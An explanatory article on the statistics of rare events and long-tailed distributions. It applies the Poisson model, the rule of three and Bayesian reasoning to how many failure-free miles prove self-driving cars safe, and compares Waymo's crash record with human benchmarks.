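# The statistics of rare events and the experience needed to cover a long tail

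## Rare events, long tails and three questions about experience

The statistics of rare events deals with outcomes so infrequent that a record of ordinary length contains few or none of them, such as a fatal crash, a reactor fault or a soldier killed by a horse. A related difficulty arises when there are many kinds of rare event. A driver may never encounter a mattress on the highway, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a flooded underpass at night, but most drivers eventually encounter something of that sort. Engineers speak of a long tail when many kinds of situation are each rare but together make up a share of activity too large to ignore. Both difficulties affect any person or machine that learns from experience. Self-driving cars have made them practical problems, because their makers must both show that failures are rare and prepare the cars for situations that hardly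 ever occur.

### Exposure, failure rate and the Poisson model

Counting rare events starts with *exposure*, the amount of activity in which the event could have happened. In its glossary of reliability terms, Idaho National Laboratory defines exposure time as the time during which the event can occur and requires a stated unit, such as reactor-critical-years. The natural unit is the mile for cars and the query for a system that answers questions. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure.

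If the failure rate is constant and failures are independent of one another, the number of failures follows the Poisson distribution. For a rate r and an exposure n, the expected count is rn, and the probability of exactly k failures is exp(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!. Setting k = 0 gives the probability of no failures, exp(−rn). The same result comes from dividing the exposure into m small slices, each with a chance rn/m of containing a failure. The chance that no slice contains a failure is (1 − rn/m)^m, which approaches exp(−rn) as m increases.

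If a delivery driver damages the van once per 100,000 miles on average and drives 10,000 miles a year, rn is 0.1 for one year and the chance of a clean record is exp(−0.1), about 90%. Over ten years rn is 1, so one accident is expected, but the chance of a clean record is still 37%. An employer with a hundred such drivers expects ten accidents a year, and the chance of a year without one is about 1 in 22,000. The formula gives the same result for one driver over ten years as for ten drivers over one year. The National Academies use it in the same way for reliability tests of defense systems, multiplying the total hours on test across all the articles tested by the failure rate to get the expected number of failures.

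Real data can follow the model closely. The best-known example is a table of deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army, which Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published in 1898 and which is available in translation from the University of York. The table covers ten army corps over twenty years, or 200 corps-years, with 122 deaths according to Memorial University, a rate of 0.61 per corps-year. Since exp(−0.61) is about 0.543, one would expect 108.7 corps-years without a death, and there were 109. One corps lost four men in a single year. Chance alone produces a year with four or more deaths about once in every 280 corps-years, so one in 200 is no reason to suspect that something was wrong in that corps.

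Both assumptions can fail. New software changes a car's failure rate, and a storm or a power cut affects many cars at once, so their failures cluster.

### Common and rare kinds of situation

A failure rate counts all failures together. To describe what a learner has encountered, we have to sort its exposure into *kinds of situation*, meaning classes of circumstances that call for the same response. We can choose how finely to sort. "Pedestrian in the road" may be one kind, or dozens if people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people carrying ladders each get their own class. Linguists face the same problem when they count words. Altmann (2024) notes in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that no single definition settles whether a plural is a separate word, though the overall pattern of word frequencies is fairly robust to the answer. This robustness may not hold for traffic situations.

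Once the kinds are fixed, we can rank them from the most common (k = 1) downward and see how fast their frequencies fall. On a geometric list, each kind is rarer than the one before by a constant factor. If the factor is two, the frequencies are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the first ten kinds cover all but one part in 1,024 of exposure. Moving ten places down this geometric list always divides the frequency by about a thousand. On a power-law list, the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k^a, where a is the *tail exponent*. When a is near 1, the tenth kind is about a tenth as common as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth. The further down the power-law list we start, the less the frequency falls over the next ten places, which is why the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of exposure.

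The closer a is to 1, the heavier the tail. For an endless list, a must be greater than 1. Altmann explains that the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so frequencies that fall this slowly cannot add up to 1. The arithmetic for three endless lists shows how much the exponent matters.

| Share of exposure outside the commonest kinds | first 10 | first 1,000 | first million |
|---|---|---|---|
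| Geometric, halving each time | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |
| Power law, a = 2 | 6% | 0.06% | 0.00006% |
| Power law, a = 1.25 | 48% | 15% | 3% |

A learner that had mastered the thousand most common kinds on the last of these lists would still face one it hadn't mastered 15% of the time.

Words are an everyday example. *The* and *of* appear in almost every sentence, while most words in the dictionary are hardly ever used. According to *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech*, 0.3% of English word types account for half of all the words used. The power law for words is named after the linguist George Zipf. Altmann finds that an exponent of 1 describes single books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* remarkably well. In collections of millions of books, the common words still follow that exponent, but the frequencies of the rare ones fall off faster. The law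 is an approximation. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 texts, and the most successful version passed a statistical test on a little over 40% of them.

The shape of the list is much less certain for driving. *Driving the long tail*, by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, models driving situations as a power law and uses an exponent of 1.25 in its example, the value in the last row of the table. Mobileye chose that value because it implies a learning rate in the range seen in practice, which is weaker evidence than a count of situations on the road would be. In his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), an engineer who specializes in the safety of self-driving cars, put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his curve for the real world.

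### Many rare kinds, or a few enormous harms

In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart define a quantity as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly, as x grows, than under any exponential distribution. They also warn that different research communities use "heavy-tailed", "long-tailed" and "fat-tailed" for different things. In discussions of safety, the confusion is usually between frequency and severity. A tail of frequency consists of many kinds of situation, each of them rare. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) uses the term in this sense when it describes a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises on the road. A tail of severity concerns the size of single events. Earthquakes are the standard case, since the energy they release follows a power law and the rare, very large ones cause a disproportionate share of the damage.

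Either tail can occur without the other. A hundred thousand odd situations in a parking lot may lead to nothing worse than a dented bumper. Earthquakes are a single kind of event, but their effects range from rattling a cup to destroying a city. From here on, "long tail" means the tail of frequency, which is the one a learner has to cover.

Severity still matters when estimating the average harm per failure. Suppose 999 failures in every 1,000 cost $1 and the remaining one costs $10,000. The true average is about $11. A sample of 100 failures misses the expensive one about 90% of the time, and the sample average is then $1. If the sample includes it, the average jumps to about $101. No sample of that size gives an average close to the true one, and most give one that is far too low. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, illustrates the effect of extreme values with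 a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to an unusually large total, many of them are probably a little taller than average, but if their Instagram followers add up to a million, one of them is probably famous.

More data makes an average more reliable, but only slowly when the tail is long. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated how many observations from a power law make an average as stable as 30 observations from a bell curve do. A one-sided power law of sizes with exponent 3 requires 543. With an exponent of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, it takes more than a billion additional observations. These exponents describe the distribution of event sizes and differ from the tail exponent a of a ranked list. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*,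 applied similar reasoning to two thousand years of wars and estimated that the true mean number of casualties is considerably larger than the mean of the wars on record.

Insurers have begun to worry about the same thing in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that losses caused by AI agents could become heavy-tailed if little is done about extreme risks, and that with a heavy enough tail an insurer gains nothing by diversifying, since one loss can dwarf the losses on all its other policies combined. This is a forecast, and even for large cyberattacks, which have a longer history, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) reports that the literature contains too few cases to test properly for a power law.

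Counting failures avoids much of this trouble, because each failure adds one to the count however bad it was. But a scratch and a death then count the same unless the analyst tallies them separately.

### Three questions about experience

A claim that a system "has enough experience" can answer any of three questions. The first is whether the record proves that the failure rate is low. RAND, an American research institute, addressed this question in 2016 when it estimated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive. The second is whether the system has encountered most kinds of situation, which depends on the unseen share, the probability that the next situation is of a kind it has never encountered. The third is whether the system can handle a given kind of situation, previously encountered or not.

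An example from Koopman's slides shows how the first two questions differ. In it, two fleets of self-driving cars each run into one unsafe surprise per million miles, and each fleet drives a billion miles. The first fleet's surprises come in 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles, the fleet has met every kind about ten times, and its engineers, with luck, have fixed them all. The second fleet's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so the fleet has met only about 1% of them. If its engineers fix every one of those, the distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

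Before any fixes, both fleets have logged about 1,000 surprises, so the total does not distinguish them. Suppose human drivers have a comparable failure once per 500,000 miles, the benchmark rate. They would have had about 2,000 failures over the same distance, and chance typically moves a Poisson count of 1,000 by only about 32, its square root. The second fleet has therefore shown that it fails less often than people do, although it has met almost none of the kinds of situation that cause it to fail and cannot handle any of them.

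If the benchmark is instead one failure per 10 million miles, the first fleet has met every kind of event on its list, but its recorded failure rate is ten times too high. Meeting every kind also does not guarantee that the repairs work, because retraining can fail and leave the fleet making mistakes its engineers already know about.

Alternatively, the second fleet's engineers could program the cars to reliably slow down and stop safely whenever something looks odd. The cars could then handle nearly all of the roughly 99,000 kinds of event they have never encountered. They would be safer from the day of the change, but nobody would have proved it yet, because the billion miles driven with the old software provide little evidence about the new software.

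Robotaxis have already handled one familiar situation badly. Tech Brew (2026) notes that Waymo's robotaxis have had trouble around school buses too often for it to count as an edge case, the industry's term for a rare or unusual situation. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report that a school district tried and failed to help train the cars to stop for its buses.

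He also gives an example of the reverse from his own driving. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, with what looked like room to pass between them. Something felt wrong, so he slowed down, and then noticed the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a leash that ran across the gap, a cable too thin for him to see.

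## How much failure-free experience proves that a failure is rare

A delivery driver who damages the van once per 100,000 miles has about a 90% chance of a clean first year. A driver who is twice as accident-prone has an 82% chance, so an employer learns very little from one clean year about which kind of driver they have. A longer clean record is more informative, because a high failure rate becomes less plausible as the clean miles accumulate.

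### The rule of three

If failures occur at a rate r, the chance of none in n units of exposure is exp(−rn). By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would have given the observed record a chance of less than 5%. The chance of no failures falls to 5% when rn reaches −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, so a record of n units without a failure bounds the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. If the driver has no accidents in ten years, or 100,000 miles, the bound is three accidents per 100,000 miles. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7.

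The result is almost the same when doctors count patients instead of miles. If each operation has a probability q of a given complication, the chance of n operations without one is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 0.05 again gives an upper bound on q close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this rule to a medical audience in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact calculation gives 9.5%. They wrote for surgeons during a boom in endoscopic surgery, when, they reported, some surgeons were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations.

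*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors, so it moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk, or one patient in 33, which is not reassuring. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 patients without an arrest, or 15 years at the same pace.

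The 95% is the chance that the test would have shown at least one failure if the true rate were at the bound. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the rate is below the bound. The rule uses only the record, so a newly licensed teenager and a driving instructor who each drive 10,000 miles without a failure get the same bound, though nobody believes they are equally safe.

### How many miles RAND required

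RAND's estimate applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took as their benchmark rate the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They defined the reliability R as the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. The confidence C that n clean miles provide is then 1 − R^n, which they solved for the distance:

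n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With R = 1 − 0.0000000109 and C = 95%, n is 275 million miles. Dividing 3 by the benchmark rate, as in the rule of three, again gives the same result. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for vehicle components, n would be 64 million miles.

Americans together drive 275 million miles in about 50 minutes. Google's self-driving cars covered only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million. Even then, a failure-free record would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

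An insurer setting a premium wants a rough estimate of the failure rate, not just an upper bound, and that requires some failures to occur. A Poisson count x typically varies by about √x, so a 95% confidence interval runs from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires 1.96/√x to be at most 0.2, so x must be at least about 96. If the cars kill people as often as human drivers do, the imagined fleet would reach 96 deaths after 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving.

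Kalra and Paddock then asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are *better* than people. If H is the human rate and L the lower rate that the cars actually achieve, the required distance is

n = L × (z / (H − L))²

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For cars that are 20% better, the formula gives 5 billion miles. Over that distance one would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the cars, and the gap is just large enough to count as statistically significant. But chance pushes the cars' actual count above 43 about as often as below it. A fleet that really is 20% better would therefore fail this test half the time.

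The probability that a test detects a real improvement is its *statistical power*, here 50%. Raising the power to 80% means adding 0.842 to z, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving. The gap H − L is squared in the denominator, so small improvements take far more miles to prove. If the cars were 5% better than people, proving it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the 100 cars.

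Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, and the distances shrink in proportion.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
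| Cars 20% better than people, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars are safe by test-driving them before releasing them to the public. That conclusion depends on fleet size. If 10,000 cars drove at the same pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But a company can only run that many cars once it is carrying passengers, as Waymo has done for hundreds of millions of miles, and by then it has already decided that the cars are safe enough.

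### What a death costs, and what a large improvement saves

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. If one person does, the test can still succeed, but the cars have to drive further. Let m be the average number of deaths that human drivers would cause over the test distance. The chance of at most one death at the human rate is exp(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is 4.74, or at 435 million miles. With two deaths the distance is 578 million miles, and with ten it is about 1.56 billion.

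The developer has to choose the number of permitted deaths in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 275 million miles if no one has died, but to continue to 435 million if there has been one death. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers then have two chances to pass, which raises their probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer also extends the test to 578 million miles after a second death, the probability rises to more than 9%.

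Much safer cars need far fewer test miles. Suppose the cars would prevent 80% of deaths. They would then have a 55% chance of passing a test of 275 million miles that permits no deaths. Their chance would rise to 75% in a test of 435 million miles that permits one death, and to 87% in a test of 578 million miles that permits two. At least an 80% chance of passing therefore requires about 580 million miles, a twentieth of the distance needed for cars that are 20% better.

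RAND's formula gives only 177 million miles for the same case, which is too few. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate, so the cars could never pass. The formula uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, to approximate the Poisson distribution. Kalra and Paddock recommend this approximation when one expects more than 30 failures, but with an 80% improvement, one expects only 0.4 in 177 million miles. Their formula for 80% power stops meeting the condition once the improvement exceeds about 31%. Medical researchers have the same problem, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the usual approximations cannot be applied when no adverse events have occurred. For x events, the approximate interval runs from x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. When x = 0, both ends are zero, which wrongly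 implies that there is no risk.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure, although an icy road at night is more dangerous than an empty one at noon. This variation does little harm as long as the test contains each type of mile in the right proportion, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, even if their rates differ. Thomas made this point when safety engineers discussed RAND's figures on a mailing list. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) adds the condition that the cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

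If they don't, the error can be large. Suppose a car drives a tenth of its miles in bad weather, and half of its fatal crashes would happen on those miles. If the developer tests only in good weather, the measured death rate will be only 56% of the true one, however many miles the test fleet drives.

Clustered failures also weaken the evidence. Two deaths in one crash count as only one independent event. If the average fatal crash killed 1.1 people, a clean record would have to be 10% longer to support the same bound on deaths. Larger clusters are more worrying. A faulty map update could send a thousand cars the wrong way down the same kind of street, and nobody could predict that from the clean miles they drove before the update.

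The assumption of unchanged software is harder to defend. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, Koopman (2025) pointed out that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in the environment. If each weekly update reset the count to zero, RAND's 100 cars would drive only about 420,000 miles on each version. That is enough to show only that the death rate is below about 650 times the human rate.

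Resetting the count completely is too pessimistic, since most updates don't change most of the car's behavior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant as the driving software changes if a simple safety system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, catches most of the software's mistakes. That could justify keeping the count. They call this only a first approximation, because new software makes new mistakes that the safety system may not catch. For large changes they model the old and new failure rates together, so an assessor who can justify some belief about how the two are related can carry over part of the old record.

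The benchmark rate is uncertain too, mainly because it is hard to decide what to compare. Chance would typically move a count of 32,719 deaths by only about 180, or 0.6%. But Kalra and Paddock noted that the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so cars that are safer than today's drivers might not be safer than future ones. Their benchmark also included motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Without them it would be lower, and the cars would have to drive further to show that they matched it. For less serious events, drivers fail to report many crashes, and correcting for this would raise the crash benchmark from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

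A company that selects its own benchmark can exploit the uncertainty. One example from Koopman is comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk driving. Another is counting only the crashes for which the car was mostly to blame. More miles would make such a comparison look more precise but no fairer.

### The argument over ultra-reliable software

Engineers had this argument about aircraft long before self-driving cars were on the road. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, a target that Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini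 asked whether anyone could know, before a piece of software flew, that it had met the target.

Bayesian statistics starts with what an observer believes about a failure rate before a test (the *prior*) and uses the data to turn this into a belief after the test (the *posterior*). Suppose the observer initially gives every failure rate the same weight. After a time T without failures, the probability of surviving a further time t is then T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

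An observer with a more favorable prior needs less testing, but almost all of the final confidence may then have to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, but the developer can test it for only 1,000. A failure-free test raises the observer's estimate of that chance to 50% only if the estimate was already 45.8% before the test.

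Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating test times. A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions averages 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years.

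Both papers also discuss whether debugging could shorten the wait. Software becomes more reliable as engineers remove each fault that appears, and reliability growth models extrapolate this trend. But the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total amount of testing grew nearly twelvefold.

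Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six experimental programs. In one, the first six repairs had reduced the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. To reach the aviation target, engineers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject falling disengagement rates (how often a human has to take over from a self-driving car) as direct evidence of safety.

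Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long period of running the repaired version without failures.

Another proposal was to build several versions of a program and let them vote. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would almost never fail together. In experiments, however, separate versions gave much less protection than independence would imply. Different teams make similar mistakes, and an input that is difficult for one version is often difficult for the others.

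A developer can also cite its past successes. If a method has produced n ultra-reliable systems in n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh system won't be ultra-reliable. For most software development methods, nobody had a record of ten such systems.

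Ultra-reliable systems may still exist, because the 1993 argument is only about what anyone can know before a system has been used extensively. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met their requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, and the evidence came from operating very many copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was then whether the simulator, and the program that judged the results, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, beyond which nobody could prove anything. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers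 can collect.

### How much prior evidence can save

If prior knowledge contributes most of the confidence, it matters how an assessor puts it into numbers. Even an assessor who assumes no prior knowledge has to choose a way to express that. Giving every failure rate equal weight produces a 95% bound of 3/n after a clean record, the same as the rule of three. Another standard choice, which weights each rate r by 1/√r, gives about 1.9/n. With that weighting, the bound reaches the human death rate after 176 million clean miles instead of 275 million, about a third fewer, solely because of the choice of formula. A weighting of 1/r, which is also sometimes taken to represent ignorance, gives no usable bound when there have been no failures.

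*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) criticizes such formulas because they can give conflicting advice, and recommends a prior that contains all the available information. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", since cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. This is difficult to apply to safety-critical systems, because a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and nobody has evidence for so much detail. When the data contain few or no failures, the details invented to complete the prior may determine the result.

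*Conservative Bayesian inference*, the method that Zhao and colleagues use, requires much less from an assessor. The assessor states only how confident they are that the system has met some engineering goal, for example 80% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence, so unstated assumptions cannot raise that confidence.

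For a clean record, the least favorable prior turns out to be simple. It puts all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal G and all of the doubt just above the required rate H, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal and c the confidence required after the test, the number of clean miles follows from their theorem:

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (H − G)

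For a required confidence of 95% and the human death rate as H, the formula gives the following distances.

| Confidence, before the test, that the goal has been met | Goal: 100 times safer than people | Goal: twice as safe as people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million clean miles | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |

An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than people can stop testing after a quarter of the distance that RAND calculated. One who is 50% sure needs almost exactly RAND's full distance. A skeptic who gives the cars a 10% chance needs much more, so the rule of three understates the distance that skeptics need.

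The saving therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence in a goal as ambitious as 100 times safer before the cars have driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues mention that developers have proposed goals of two or three orders of magnitude. They think the confidence could come from simulation and from the verification of simple safety systems. Ideally, it would start from the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone collects such figures, including how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. Without them, an assessor's 90% is mostly an opinion, yet the table shows that it can reduce the required driving by hundreds of millions of miles.

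The method also requires much more driving if a failure occurs. The assessor must state a lowest conceivable failure rate, which is above zero because tires and engines can fail even in a perfectly programmed car. Zhao and colleagues use one death per 10^15 miles as an illustration. Suppose an assessor starts with 50% confidence that the cars meet the goal of being 100 times safer, and one person dies during the test. Under the least favorable prior, cars that meet the goal are now nearly perfect and would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that these cars don't meet it. The required distance rises from 273 million miles to about 1.76 billion, compared with 435 million under the classical test. An assessor who finds this excessive can state more detailed beliefs, but then has to find evidence for them.

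A cautious prior does not make up for poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's planned maneuver. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. They show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not which kind of failure it was, an assessor who tries to use the data conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

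Prior evidence is perhaps most useful for deciding how to begin. Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and colleagues' confidence bootstrapping approach, in which a company deploys its cars in stages and at each stage has to predict safe operation only for a limited period. The formula T/(T + t) shows why this is easier than proving a long-run rate. If an assessor starts by giving every rate equal weight, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has a 95% chance of driving the next 5.3 million without one. After a billion miles without a death, it has the same chance of driving another 53 million without one. The fleet can grow as its record does, but the first cars have no record, so the decision to deploy them has to depend on other evidence.

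## What hundreds of millions of driverless miles have shown

RAND's 275 million miles came to 12.5 years of driving because Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of only 100 cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, has now driven that far. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million *rider-only* miles, Waymo's term for miles with no human driver in the vehicle. At the pace Waymo (2026) reported in June, more than 4 million miles a week, they passed 275 million in early July. Waymo had not published a newer total by late November, but the forecasting site FutureSearch put the pace at about 6 million miles a week by then, which suggests a total between 350 and 400 million.

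Waymo's larger fleet reduced the time needed to collect the miles, but not the number of miles needed. Its record starts in September 2020, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Waymo took nearly five years to reach 100 million miles, a milestone that Carrier Management (2025) reported in July 2025, when the fleet had about 1,500 vehicles. The next 171 million miles took about a year, during which the fleet grew to nearly 3,900. Each of those cars drove about 1,000 miles a week, a quarter of what RAND had assumed for cars driving nonstop.

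RAND's test required 275 million miles without a death. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, so reaching that mileage does not complete the test. The record is much more informative about injuries, which are common enough to count.

### Injuries and serious crashes

Waymo publishes its crash rates, the rates for human drivers in the same areas, and the number of crashes it estimates it has avoided. The expected and actual counts in the table follow from those figures.

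| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 |

The comparison covers surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, which is fair because the benchmark does too.

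Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi usually collides with someone else's car, so its rate has to be compared with the rate per driver. Comparing it with the rate per crash would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy, so it probably understates its reductions in those.

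Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82% too. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

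The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. The age of the car seems to matter little. In a study Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average vehicle and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

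### The insurance institute's study

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Its researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' cars with the automation engaged, and judged 22% of them reportable. They included any crash in which an airbag deployed, for example, but excluded one if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

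Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent than those of human drivers, which is close to the figure in Waymo's own analysis.

Waymo had 76% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, but it had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and the figure rested on too few miles to be reliable. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

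San Francisco is harder to interpret, because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses count different crashes. Waymo also adjusts each city's benchmark for where its cars drive, and dense districts generally have higher crash rates. This may help explain why its injury benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 per million miles, is more than twice the one for Los Angeles.

The institute's researchers used mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates. Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes usually do less harm, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from the streets Waymo drives on.

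### What a city with no serious crashes can prove

Waymo's three serious crashes all happened in Phoenix and San Francisco, judging by the percentages it publishes for each area. For the other three areas, which had none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of serious crashes. For Phoenix and San Francisco, the previous section's method for a test with one or two failures gives the upper bounds.

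| Area | Miles | Serious crashes expected | Waymo's count | 95% upper bound, per million miles | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

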